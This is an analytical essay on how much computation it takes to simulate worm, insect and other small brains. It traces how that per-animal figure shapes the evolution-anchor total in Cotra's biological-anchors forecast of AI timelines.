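Two estimates that share an input can agree even if that input is wrong. For a spiking brain, traversed edges per second (TEPS) equals the event-based budget at one FLOP per signal, so comparing the two can't reveal a wrong synapse count. The retina networks are better evidence because they come from different data. Their agreement with the simulation ranges suggests that those ranges are reasonable for imitating neurons one by one, but it is weak evidence of how much computation the animal's behaviour requires.

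The figures from Moravec's scale and the bee classifier are mostly 100 to 100,000 times lower than the simulation ranges for insects. Behaving like an insect may take far less arithmetic than copying its neurons, or the robots and classifiers may do only a small part of what an insect does. Both sets of figures are below the upper limit implied by the fly's energy use, so that limit can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

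Adding abilities to one program would be a better test. At 4e6 FLOP/s each, it would take about 1,250 separate skills like the bee's picture matching to reach 5e9 FLOP/s, the low end of the bee's simulation range. Skills that share the same early visual processing would add less, so a program could probably do a great many of the things a bee does before it needed that much computation. Nobody has built a program that does enough of them to test this.

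## Where human-brain methods fail in small nervous systems

Scaling down a human figure is the quickest way to estimate a small animal's computation, but the result depends heavily on whether one scales by neurons or by synapses. Carlsmith thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the human brain. The human brain has 1e11 neurons, so this is 1e4 FLOP/s per neuron, or 3e6 FLOP/s for the nematode's 302 neurons. Dividing by the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses instead gives 1 to 10 FLOP/s per synapse, or 7e3 to 7e4 FLOP/s for the nematode's 7,000 synapses, which is lower by a factor of 43 to 430.

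The worm's nervous system is equivalent to between one and seven human neurons by synapse count, but 302 by neuron count. The estimates differ because worm neurons have so few synapses. Haspel and colleagues point out that a cortical neuron in a rodent receives input from thousands of others, about as many as there are connections in the worm's whole nervous system.

### Scaling by neurons and by synapses

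The gap between the two answers depends only on how densely each brain is wired:

figure scaled by neurons / figure scaled by synapses = human synapses per neuron / animal's synapses per neuron.

People have 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and the fruit fly has 930, so the two rules give answers for the fly that differ by a factor of 1 to 11. The table applies both rules to five animals and compares the results with the bottom-up ranges derived from each animal's own neurons and synapses. It also includes a published figure from *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), which allows one to ten million operations per second for each "uncomplicated" model neuron in any species.

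| Animal | Synapses per neuron | Scaled by neurons | Scaled by synapses | Schons's figure per neuron | Bottom-up range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 21 | 3e6 | 7e3 to 7e4 | 3e8 to 3e9 | 1e5 to 1e9 |
| Zebrafish larva | 240 to 290 | 1.2e9 to 1.4e9 | 3.3e7 to 3.3e8 | 1.2e11 to 1.4e12 | 1.5e9 to 2e11 |
| Fruit fly | 930 | 1.4e9 | 1.3e8 to 1.3e9 | 1.4e11 to 1.4e12 | 1e9 to 2e11 |
| Honeybee | 600 to 5,500, extrapolated | 5.5e9 to 8.5e9 | 5e8 to 3e10 | 5.5e11 to 8.5e12 | 5e9 to 2e12 |
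| Mouse | 1,400 to 3,300 | 7e11 | 1e11 to 2.3e12 | 7e13 to 7e14 | 1e12 to 2e14 |

Scaling by neuron count does surprisingly well, giving figures inside the bottom-up range or no more than about 30% below it. But this is only weak evidence that the ranges are right, because the human figure being scaled, 1e15 FLOP/s, is close to the 1.3e15 needed to run an Izhikevich model of every human neuron, and the low ends of most of the ranges come from the same model.

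How well scaling by neuron count works depends on how the program handles synapses. With Izhikevich neurons and one FLOP per synapse per second, a human neuron with 10,000 synapses requires 23,000 FLOP/s and a worm neuron about 13,000, so scaling by neuron count would overestimate the worm's figure less than twofold. If the program instead updates every synapse each millisecond, the human neuron requires 10 million FLOP/s and the worm neuron 34,000, and the overestimate would be about 300-fold.

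Published figures for larger brains can mislead in the same way. The website of Zanichelli and colleagues gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s for the mouse and about 10 exaFLOP/s (1e19 FLOP/s) for a human. That ratio of 1,000 to 2,000 is close to the ratio of their neuron counts, about 1,200. But mice and people have similar numbers of synapses per neuron, so comparing them doesn't show whether computation scales with neurons or with synapses. Scaling the mouse figure down to the worm gives 2e10 to 4e10 FLOP/s by neurons and 1.4e8 to 6e8 FLOP/s by synapses. The synapse-based estimate is more believable because Zanichelli and colleagues find that synapses account for most of the computation in budgets like these.

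Schons gives the same 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s for the mouse, although 70 million neurons at one to ten million operations per second each would need only 0.07 to 0.7 petaFLOP/s. The per-neuron figure is based on 100 to 10,000 parameters per neuron. A worm neuron with 21 synapses may need far fewer, so the table's 3e8 to 3e9 FLOP/s is probably too high for a simple model of the worm.

Scaling down a human-brain estimate also relies on assumptions that may not fit small nervous systems. It assumes that neurons have an average firing rate (graded neurons don't), that a worm or fly neuron computes about as much as a human one, and that synapses carry nearly all the signals that matter.

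### What a single neuron can compute

An animal with few neurons might do more computation with each one. One well-studied example is the T4 cell in the fly's optic lobe, which responds to a bright edge moving in a particular direction. Groschner and colleagues (2022) recorded from T4 cells and their input neurons, and worked out how a T4 cell performs something close to a multiplication.

In the dark, one of the input neurons keeps chloride channels in the T4 cell open, which holds the cell's voltage near its resting level. An edge moving in the preferred direction silences this neuron first, so the channels close. It then activates other inputs that excite the cell. The cell's voltage above rest is roughly

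V = E × g_e / (g_leak + g_i + g_e),

where g_e is how far the excitatory channels are open, g_i is the same for the chloride channels, g_leak is the cell's constant leak, and E is the voltage towards which excitation pushes the cell. Take E = 60 millivolts, g_leak = 1 and, in the dark, g_i = 4. Excitation of g_e = 1 on its own raises the voltage by 10 millivolts. Closing the chloride channels on its own does nothing. Both together raise it by 30 millivolts, three times what adding the separate effects would give.

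A program can compute this in about four operations per update. A fly has roughly 6,000 T4 cells, so at 1,000 updates a second they would need 2.4e7 FLOP/s, about 1% of the Izhikevich figure for the whole brain. The formula also requires no internal detail of the cell, so any single-compartment model that tracks how open the channels are will reproduce it. Models that only add up weighted inputs will not. Lappalainen and colleagues' visual network is one of these simpler models, yet it correctly identified the T4 cells as motion detectors, so a threshold can apparently produce much of the multiplication's effect.

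The locust's collision-detecting neuron performs a longer calculation. Its firing rate follows the speed at which an approaching object's image expands, multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the image grows. The rate therefore peaks when the image reaches a certain size, shortly before a collision. The cell seems to multiply by taking the logarithm of the speed, subtracting a term for the size, and reversing the logarithm when it turns its voltage into spikes. If a logarithm and an exponential each take ten operations, the calculation takes about 22 FLOPs. At 1,000 updates a second, that is 2.2e4 FLOP/s, compared with 1.2e6 for a one-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron.

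The short formula takes the size and speed of the image as given, but the locust has to extract them from thousands of inputs spread across its eye. In 2018 Dewell and Gabbiani found that the neuron responds more strongly to a solid approaching shape than to the same pattern of darkening scattered across the scene. This preference depends on particular channels in the dendrites and affects whether the locust tries to escape. A program based on size and speed alone would treat the two scenes alike. Simple descriptions of a neuron can therefore fail when experimenters try new stimuli. Adding this preference to the program need not take many more FLOPs, however.

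In the worm's RIA neuron, Hendricks and colleagues (2012) found that head motor neurons cause separate local calcium signals by triggering the release of calcium stored inside the cell. Sensory input causes another signal along the whole fibre at once, which adds to the local ones. A program could therefore describe RIA with three numbers, one shared and two local, and two additions. If every neuron in the worm needed three compartments, the Hodgkin-Huxley figure would rise from 3.6e8 to 1.1e9 FLOP/s.

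CT1, a large visual neuron in the fly, is a more extreme case. In 2019 Meier and Borst reported that it works as about 1,400 nearly independent units, one for each column of the visual field in each of two layers. Even so, counting the units of both CT1 cells separately adds only 2% to the fly's 139,255 neurons.

### How much dendrites could add

These examples come from a few cells, and other cells could be more complicated. Amodei argues from the branching shape of dendrites that a neuron performs at most 11 FLOPs per input per update.

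The upper limit is much tighter in small nervous systems than in large ones. A worm neuron with 21 inputs would take at most 231 FLOPs per update. At 140 updates per second, the minimum for fast worm signals, all 302 neurons would take at most 9.8e6 FLOP/s, close to the existing high case of 7.4e6. For the fly, with 930 synapses per neuron and 1,000 updates per second, the limit is 1.4e12 FLOP/s, seven times the top of the fly's range.

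*The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2018) gives much higher figures. Its event-based estimates are 1e9 FLOP/s for the fruit fly and 1e10 for the honeybee, but adding computation inside neurons raises them to 1.2e15 and 1.2e16. These totals correspond to roughly 10,000 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron, with about 1e5 neurons in the fly and 1e6 in the bee. Collins argues that a simulated insect brain needs realistic dendrites as well as accurate wiring. One of his examples is a multi-compartment model of a fly motor neuron that predicted where along the cell particular currents flow.

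That is a good reason to use many compartments to explain currents, but it does not show that the rest of the brain responds to those details. Collins also describes a method that needs less computation, developed by Ujfalussy and colleagues, which replaces a detailed neuron with a tree of simple units. Each unit adds its inputs and applies one nonlinear function, much as Amodei suggests. After fitting, the tree behaved very much like the detailed model.

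Deep networks that imitate a pyramidal cell suggest a similar upper figure for the fly. The smallest took about 1.6e7 FLOP/s, so running one for every fly neuron would take 2.2e12 FLOP/s. The comparison is rough because the simulated cell was mammalian, though its 1,278 inputs are not far from the fly's average of 930. Amodei's limit also has a weakness, because spikes that travel back through the dendrites could make a program go over the same branches more than once. Even so, 1e12 FLOP/s looks like a more reasonable upper figure for the fly than 1e15.

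### Gap junctions, glia and chemistry inside the cell

Carlsmith's formula leaves out gap junctions, of which the worm has 890. Updating them all 100 times a second, at four FLOPs each, takes 3.6e5 FLOP/s, about 50 times the worm's synaptic budget at one FLOP per synapse per second. When the synapses are also updated 100 times a second, gap junctions make up only 18% of the worm's low case and 7% of its high case.

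Nobody has counted the fly's gap junctions, but the giant fibres that trigger its escape jump depend on them. If the fly had three gap junctions per neuron, as the worm does, updating them every millisecond would take 1.7e9 FLOP/s, nearly doubling the Izhikevich figure for the brain.

Glia, the non-neuronal cells of the nervous system, are less of a concern in the worm than in people because the worm has only 56 of them. If each glial cell took as much computation as a neuron, glia would add at most 19% to the worm's total but could double the human total.

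Chemistry inside the cell is harder to scale from the human brain to the worm. Carlsmith cites a suggestion by the neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla that it performs about 1e6 "computations per second" in each neuron. At that rate the worm would need 3e8 per second, about as many as Hodgkin-Huxley models of all its neurons. But much of this chemistry happens at synapses, and the worm has only 21 per neuron, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 in the human brain. Scaling by synapses lowers the figure to between 6e5 and 6e6. No measurement in the worm shows which scaling is right.

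### Wiring and measured signals in the worm

The worm's wiring diagram is a poor guide to which neurons influence which. Haspel and colleagues cite nine studies that support this. The most direct test came from Randi and colleagues (2023), who used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording calcium signals from the others. They measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. These measurements differed from the predictions of an anatomy-based model, and they predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

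Dvali and colleagues later compared the same measurements with the wiring diagram as a whole. The groups of neurons that influenced each other most did not match the groups in the wiring, except in the pharynx, the worm's throat. The most influential neurons also differed from the best-connected ones.

A mismatch of this kind does not by itself increase the FLOPs needed. If the wiring is right but the connection strengths are wrong, the program stores different weights and does the same arithmetic. The program needs more computation if signals travel along routes missing from the wiring diagram.

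Randi and colleagues found such routes by repeating the experiment in mutant worms that can't properly release dense-core vesicles, the packets that carry neuropeptides. They compared these worms with normal ones and found many signals that depended on the vesicles, often between neurons with no direct connection. Some took effect in less than a second. This weakens one of Carlsmith's reasons for leaving peptides out of the human estimate, which is that they act slowly.

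Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues (2023) mapped where peptides could carry signals in the worm by combining the positions of its neurons with data on which peptides each neuron makes and which receptors it has. They found 31,479 possible links between neurons, 14 times the 2,194 synaptic connections. At one FLOP per link per second, these links alone would take 3e4 FLOP/s, three times Cotra's figure for the entire worm. Updating each link ten times a second, fast enough to follow most changes that take a few tenths of a second, would take 6.3e5 FLOP/s at two FLOPs per update.

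This is probably an overestimate. The map includes every pair of neurons with the right molecules, whether or not one influences the other. Peptides also spread through the tissue, so a program could track a few shared concentrations instead of thousands of separate links. The fly has about 50 peptide genes, so a program could keep 50 local peptide concentrations for every neuron. Updating them ten times a second at two FLOPs each would take 1.4e8 FLOP/s, about 8% of the Izhikevich figure.

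A program that only has to match the worm's behaviour might need even less. Worms alternate between roaming widely and staying in a small area, often for minutes at a time. In 2013 Flavell and colleagues found that serotonin promotes staying and a peptide called PDF promotes roaming. The chemistry involves many cells, but a single two-state variable might capture its main effect on movement.

### Simple circuits

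Other insect circuits reduce to fairly simple programs. Collins describes a model of the desert ant's mushroom body, built by Ardin and colleagues in 2016, that learns a route from images. It uses Izhikevich neurons without dendrites and a simple learning rule. Each image from the route activates some Kenyon cells, and the rule weakens the synapses between those cells and a single output neuron. Later, the simulated ant turns in different directions and goes where the output neuron is least active, because that view is the most familiar. A program could skip the neurons and compare each view with stored images, although that might take more computation if the ant remembers many of them.

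Paul Christiano offered Carlsmith a more general reason to expect simple functions. He found it hard to think of any task for which the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are useful because of something simpler units lack. Other experts pointed out that a neuron receives and sends only a limited amount of information, so its calculation is unlikely to be very complex. Carlsmith replies that short inputs can require long calculations. For example, finding the prime factors of one number of about 800 bits took about 900 core-years. But he doubts neurons do anything like this.

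The argument about limited information is stronger for a worm neuron, which receives only about seven connections. If each input carries 2.8 bits per sample, as in a housefly photoreceptor, the inputs have about a million possible combinations at any moment. A program could store the neuron's response to each combination and look it up with almost no arithmetic. The tables for all 302 neurons would have 3e8 entries, which an ordinary computer can hold. But if the response also depends on the previous sample, each neuron needs a table of about 1e12 entries, so the shortcut works only for neurons whose responses depend little on past input.

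The successful examples may also be unrepresentative. Carlsmith, prompted by Larson, warns that simple models may have failed to explain some circuits because those circuits aren't simple. He thinks the reason could instead be that researchers can more easily identify and control the inputs of sensory and motor circuits. The examples of complicated neurons, RIA and CT1, were also selected, because they attracted attention for being unusual. Neither set of examples shows what a typical worm or fly neuron does.

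### The argument from early neurons

Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted, a physicist and a neuroscientist, argued from evolution that neurons perform fairly simple calculations. The first neurons probably did something basic, such as moving part of the body in response to a chemical. Evolution usually adjusts and recombines existing parts, so it would be more likely to produce larger circuits than neurons that each perform complex computation. Human neurons also do not look very different from those of simple animals.

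Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, gave Carlsmith the opposite view, that "evolution works by adding complexity, rather than by simplification". On this view, a neuron may have accumulated many mechanisms that now matter to its function.

Evolution does sometimes simplify, though. Zanichelli and colleagues mention *Intoshia variabili*, a tiny parasite with only four to six neurons, whose group probably descends from more complex animals. Nematodes seem to have lost the sodium channels that most animals use for spikes. These cases count against De Schutter's general claim, but they also weaken the argument for simple neurons, because they show that a small nervous system today need not resemble an early one. *C. elegans* has been evolving for as long as people have, and its neurons may have gained functions that the first neurons lacked, perhaps because it has so few neurons.

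The argument also works better for human neurons than for worm neurons, because its evidence is that neurons in small animals are simple. Using it to show that worm neurons are simple would be circular. It is more persuasive for the earliest animals, because their neurons had less time to become complex. Even then, a neuron with a simple function may take a lot of computation to simulate, because a program that models its ion channels has to update them at every step.

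### Changes to the estimates

Peptides are the strongest reason to revise the estimate of the compute needed to simulate the worm. The low case of 1.2e5 FLOP/s would rise to about 7.5e5 if all the mapped peptide links matter and need ten updates a second, or to 1.8e5 if only a tenth of the links matter. The full set would add less than 10% to the high case of 7.4e6 FLOP/s. Gap junctions don't change the worm's range, because both cases already include them. For the fly, gap junctions could roughly double the lower estimates, but that depends on how many there are, and nobody has counted them.

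Computation inside neurons mainly widens the range of estimates. In the fly, it could raise the upper estimate from 2e11 to about 2e12 FLOP/s if most neurons have complex dendrites. A program that replaces known fly circuits with short formulas could need far less than the lower estimate. In the worm, the range of existing neuron models already covers most of this uncertainty, and each neuron has few inputs, which limits how much computation dendrites can add.

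Scaling down from the human brain doesn't narrow either range. Scaling by neuron count gives a fair first guess when neuron updates take most of the computation, but scaling by synapse count puts the worm's figure below its range even before peptides are added. For the mouse, both methods come close to the bottom-up range, so a human figure is a much better guide to a mouse than to a worm.

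## How much the per-animal figure moves the evolution-anchor total

Cotra's total of 1e41 FLOP is the product of 1e16 seconds, 1e21 animals and 1e4 FLOP per second for one nematode, so any change to the nematode figure changes the total by the same factor. The table replaces only that figure.

| Budget for one nematode | FLOP/s | Total over evolution, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figure | 1e4 | 1e41 |
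| Minimum updates for 3 Hz signals | 1.2e5 | 1.2e42 |
| Human figure scaled down by neurons | 3e6 | 3e43 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, no synapses | 3.6e8 | about 4e45 |
| OpenWorm's default equations | 1.4e9 | 1.4e46 |

The highest total is 140,000 times the lowest, although every row describes the same worms living for the same length of time.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from the worm

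To compare the per-animal figure with the other two inputs, suppose their 90% ranges are 1e4 to 4e8 FLOP/s, 1e20 to 1e22 animals and 6e8 to 1e9 years, with a 5% chance that each true value lies below its range and a 5% chance that it lies above. Because the inputs multiply, their logarithms add, and if the inputs are independent, the variances of the logarithms add too. If each logarithm follows a bell curve, its variance is proportional to the square of the range's width in orders of magnitude.

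| Input | 90% range | Width, orders of magnitude | Width squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per animal | 1e4 to 4e8 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 84% |
| Animals alive at a time | 1e20 to 1e22 | 2 | 4 | 16% |
| Years | 6e8 to 1e9 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.2% |

The squares add up to 25.2, so the range for the total spans about 5.0 orders of magnitude (the square root of 25.2), from 1.5e41 to 1.6e46 FLOP, centred on 5e43. Cotra's 1e41 falls just below this range because this calculation treats her 1e4 as a low value for the worm. Someone who considers 1e4 the best guess might use a range of 1e2 to 1e6. The total would then centre on 2e41, and the per-animal figure would still account for 80% of the variance.

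Narrowing the range for the worm's figure sharply reduces its share of the variance in the total. With a range of 1e5 to 1e7 FLOP/s, the worm's figure and the population each account for about half of the variance. With a range one order of magnitude wide, such as 3e5 to 3e6, the worm's share falls to 20%. With the original, wider range, knowing the worm's figure exactly would shrink the total's range from 5.0 orders of magnitude to 2.0, while knowing the population exactly would shrink it only to 4.6.

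Most of the 4.6-order-of-magnitude range in the per-animal figure comes from disagreement about what to count, so more measurements of worms would not be enough to narrow it. A forecaster who assumes one FLOP per synapse per second only has to estimate the synapse count. If that count varies from 1,300 to 8,000, as it does in the worm's brain between hatching and adulthood, the per-animal figure accounts for about 13% of the variance in the evolution-anchor total.

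The population range may also be too narrow, because it describes nematodes alive today, while the calculation needs an average over more than half a billion years. Widening it to 1e19 to 1e23 would cut the worm's share from 84% to 57%. The inputs may not be independent either. A high count of worms may include many young ones, which have fewer synapses, so the two errors could partly cancel.

A separate count suggests that the population estimate is less of a problem than the conversion to FLOPs. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* (2018), commissioned by Paul Christiano, starts from a study's average of 9,919 nematodes per kilogram of dry soil. Doubling this to allow for deeper soil gives about 3e20 nematodes on land, and surveys of the ocean floor add 9e19, for a total of about 4e20. An older claim of several million per square metre gives a total of 7e20. Both totals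 are close to Cotra's 1e21.

The blog counts past neurons in neuron-years (one neuron alive for one year). Its low estimate, 1.1e32 neuron-years, multiplies a low count of today's neurons by the 470 million years since insects evolved. Its high estimate, 6.8e32 neuron-years, assumes that the number of neurons has risen and fallen with the total mass of plants and animals over the last 540 million years. The two estimates differ by only a factor of six.

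Cotra's 1e4 FLOP/s for 302 neurons comes to 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, the blog's neuron-years come to 1e41 to 7e41 FLOP, close to her total. With Izhikevich neurons the total is 4e43 to 3e44 FLOP, and with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons it is 4e45 to 3e46 FLOP. The choice of neuron model therefore changes the total thousands of times more than the difference between the two histories does.

### Which animals do most of the computing

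The conversion rule also affects how much each group of animals contributes to the total. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put the number of insects alive at 1e19. If each had about 139,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, insects would have 1.4e24 neurons in total. The 1e21 nematodes have 3e23, so insects would have about 5 times as many neurons as nematodes. At 50 million synapses per fly and 7,000 per worm, insects would have about 70 times as many synapses. With the fly's full count of 130 million synapses, the ratio would be nearly 190 to 1.

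These ratios are too high, because most of the 1e19 animals are much smaller than fruit flies. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) combined data from around 500 sites and also estimated about 1e19 soil arthropods worldwide, about 95% of them mites and springtails. Nobody has counted a springtail's neurons, but Eukaryote Writes Blog uses an estimate of 5,800, scaled down from the fruit fly by body size.

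The table applies that figure to 95% of soil arthropods and the fruit fly figure to the other 5%. It uses 180 synapses per neuron for springtails and mites, as in the fruit fly larva. The fish figures use the blog's estimate of 4e22 to 1.4e23 neurons in the world's fish and assume 300 to 1,400 synapses per neuron.

| Group | Number alive | Neurons in total | Synapses in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 1e21 | 3e23 | 7e24 |
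| Soil arthropods, if all were fruit flies | 1e19 | 1.4e24 | 5e26 |
| Soil arthropods, with 95% mites and springtails | 1e19 | 1.2e23 | 3.5e25 |
| Fish | up to 3e16 | 4e22 to 1.4e23 | 1.3e25 to 2e26 |
| Humans | 7e9 | 7e20 | 7e23 to 7e24 |

With the more realistic mixture of sizes, nematodes have 2.4 times as many neurons in total as soil arthropods, but only a fifth as many synapses. Fish have fewer neurons in total than nematodes but could have more synapses than all the other groups combined. The synapse totals for fish and springtails are rough because both depend on ratios taken from other animals.

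Counting only nematodes, as Cotra does, therefore matters fairly little if the estimate is based on neurons. It leaves out between a third and a half of the neurons in these groups, so the total is too low by a factor of two at most. If the estimate is based on synapses, as her figure of 1e4 appears to be, counting only nematodes leaves out about 90% or more of the synapses. Including the other groups at one FLOP per synapse per second would raise her total to between 6e41 and 2e42 FLOP.

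### Costing worms and people by the same rule

Cotra's comparison of all living nematodes with all living humans is valid only if she estimates computation the same way for both. Her figures roughly meet this condition, since both imply 1 to 10 FLOP/s per synapse.

Changing the per-animal figure for worms but not for humans makes the comparison between them inconsistent. With Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, 1e21 worms perform 3.6e29 FLOP/s, about 50,000 times humanity's 7e24 FLOP/s. Applying the same model to a person's 1e11 neurons gives 1.2e17 FLOP/s per person and 8.4e26 FLOP/s for humanity. The ratio is then about 430, so applying the model only to worms inflates it 120-fold.

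The same mistake can distort the ratio between the evolution and lifetime anchors. Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from 1e15 FLOP/s over the first 32 years of life (1e9 seconds), or 1e24 FLOP, so on her figures evolution took 1e17 times as much computation as one human lifetime. Using Hodgkin-Huxley neurons for both worms and humans would raise that ratio to 3e19, while using them only for worms would raise it to nearly 4e21. A forecaster who revises the worm figure should therefore check whether the same reasoning applies to the human one.

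### Totals based on costs per neuron

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to rerun evolution eight years before Cotra did. They assumed that each of 1e19 insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, rounded to 1e5, which they considered a high estimate. They then multiplied the resulting 1e24 neurons by ten to include small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, for a total of 1e25 neurons alive at a time. That is 10 to 100 times the blog's estimate of 1e23 to 1e24.

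They then considered several estimates of the computation needed to simulate a neuron. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron and a Hodgkin-Huxley model 1.2 million. Dividing neurons into many compartments adds three or four orders of magnitude, while models that represent whole groups of neurons at once could take two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple model. They concluded that a computer would need between 1e31 and 1e44 FLOP/s to rerun a billion years of evolution in one year.

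That range covers 13 orders of magnitude, all of which come from the compute per neuron, because they hold the number of neurons and the length of time fixed. The low end doesn't follow from their inputs, though. At 1 FLOP/s per neuron, their lowest figure, simulating 1e25 neurons a billion times faster than real time takes 1e34 FLOP/s.

Their figures are also speeds, so they cannot be compared directly with Cotra's total. Multiplying the corrected range by the roughly 3e7 seconds in a year gives a total of 3e41 to 4e51 FLOP. Even their lowest estimate is three times Cotra's total, although it allows only 1 FLOP/s per neuron compared with her 33, because it assumes more neurons and a longer period.

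Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers could avoid some of this computation. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as defences against parasites, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. A program could also test how capable an animal is without simulating all its neurons for its whole life. They thought these shortcuts might reduce the total by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but knew of no good way to estimate the reduction. Reductions that large would change the total more than any plausible correction to the worm's figure.

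### Totals based on energy

Ege Erdil, who has also written on the evolution anchor, avoided counting animals by starting from the Earth's energy supply. Ahuja and Schmidt set out his steps. The Earth receives about 4e24 joules a year from the Sun and radiates about as much back into space. At a temperature of 3 kelvin, Landauer's principle would allow this energy to erase about 1e47 bits a year. Erdil then makes four reductions:

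- the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which takes off two orders of magnitude;
- one FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures, which takes off two or three;
- physical systems use much more energy than Landauer's minimum, which takes off four or five;
- most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution, which takes off another two or three.

*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* settles on 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years. Using the smallest value for every reduction would give 1e46, and using the largest would give 1e43. The discussion accepts that the bound is very loose and says that such a bound is easier to justify for a process nobody understands well.

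His method needs estimates of how far living things are from the Landauer limit and how much of the Earth's energy evolution used, but it doesn't need a figure for the worm, a neuron count or a population size. Its result still spans three orders of magnitude. It is also an upper bound, so it can't show that animals computed anything like 1e45 FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with human efficiency. *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, the spreadsheet for their draft, divides the available energy by the energy a person uses per FLOP. Counting only the brain's energy gives an upper bound of 6e40 FLOP, and counting all the food a person eats gives 2e40. The best guesses are 9e37 and 2e37, respectively, and the lower bounds are 2e36 and 2e35. Each range from lower to upper bound spans about five orders of magnitude, as does the 90% range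 based on the worm.

The upper bounds depend heavily on how much of the energy in sunlight went to computation. A brain that uses 20 watts to perform 1e15 FLOP/s takes 2e-14 joules per FLOP. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight could power 2e47 FLOP, about three million times the higher of the two bounds. The bounds therefore hold only if almost none of that energy went to computation. This is plausible, since most sunlight never reaches an animal, but it makes the bounds much less certain than the figure for sunlight.

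The per-animal figure also affects which conversion rate is reasonable. A worm's nervous system probably uses between 4e-10 and 2e-9 watts, based on the ATP estimates used for its energy ceiling. At Cotra's 1e4 FLOP/s, the worm uses 2 to 10 times as much energy per FLOP as a human brain, so human efficiency is a generous assumption. At 3e6 FLOP/s, however, it uses 30 to 150 times less energy per FLOP than the brain, and several thousand times less if its neurons are simulated with Hodgkin-Huxley models. Anyone who accepts those higher FLOP/s figures can't use human efficiency as an upper limit for worms.

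| Estimate | Total, FLOP | What it needs in place of a figure per animal |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1e41 | Nothing; it uses 1e4 FLOP/s per animal |
| Shulman and Bostrom, converted to a total | 3e41 to 4e51 | A cost per neuron |
| Eukaryote Writes Blog's neuron-years, with Izhikevich neurons | 4e43 to 3e44 | A cost per neuron |
| Erdil | 1e45 | Bit erasures per FLOP, distance from the Landauer limit, share of energy used |
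| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bounds | 2e40 to 6e40 | Human energy use per FLOP, share of energy used |

Ahuja and Schmidt also describe a much larger total of 1e60 FLOP, from a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose. The blogger assumes one FLOP per second for every atom in 1e10 people, then multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment. This estimate doesn't rely on neurons, but Ahuja and Schmidt point out that one FLOP per second per atom is probably far too low and that the factor of a million seems arbitrary.

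Most of these totals leave out the computation needed to simulate the environment, a separate objection that *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* raises. They also don't account for the possibility that evolution on Earth was lucky. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, people would find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved even if this happened on very few planets. If it was that rare, running evolution's computation once would usually fail to produce intelligence.

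Erdil tried to estimate a correction for luck from a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which intelligence requires several unlikely steps in a row. With N such steps, the chance of completing them all in time T is roughly proportional to T^N. If only one planet in 1e20 succeeds in the time available, making success likely would take about 10^(20/N) times as long, which is 100 times as long for ten steps and 1e20 times as long for one. Ahuja and Schmidt put the likely correction at zero to six orders of magnitude, so it could exceed the entire uncertainty about the worm.

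### The anchor's weight and its standing in 2026

The worm's figure affects Cotra's forecast much less than it affects her evolution total, partly because she gives the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. She also multiplies the total by a second distribution, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, to allow for engineers needing more or less computation than evolution did. Including this distribution with the three ranges above reduces the per-animal figure's share of the variance from 84% to roughly 7%.

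A higher figure for the worm also strengthens one of Cotra's reasons for expecting AI training to need less computation than evolution did. She points out that training AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 1e23 FLOP, less than a second of computation by all her nematodes. If evolution's computation were a good guide to what training needs, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt make a similar point about GPT-4, whose training took an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP. This is two seconds of the nematodes' computation at Cotra's figure, and less than a ten-thousandth of a second if their neurons are simulated with the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

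The worm's figure matters more to someone who uses the anchor as an upper limit. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends Cotra's method as a way to set such limits, while accepting most of the criticisms of its details. A limit of 4e45 FLOP is less likely to be too low than one of 1e41, but it also rules out less. Suppose someone spreads their probability evenly over every order of magnitude between GPT-4's training compute and the limit. Raising the worm's figure 40,000-fold moves the limit from 1e41 to 4e45, but lowers the probability for each order of magnitude only from about 6% to 5%.

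*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its central training requirement of about 3e36 FLOP and its range of 1e33 to 1e41 FLOP from Cotra's distribution. The top of that range equals her evolution-anchor total.

In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt considered Cotra's report less informative than when it appeared, because forecasters could by then extrapolate from the progress of real AI systems. They cite critics including Marius Hobbhahn, who would cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would discard all the biological anchors.

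By early 2026, the central forecast of the 2050s in Cotra's report no longer looked plausible. Cotra had put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, but Astral Codex Ten gives the measured rate as about 200%. With growth in hardware and spending included, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, while she had expected 3.6-fold. Putting the measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model moved its forecast for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030.

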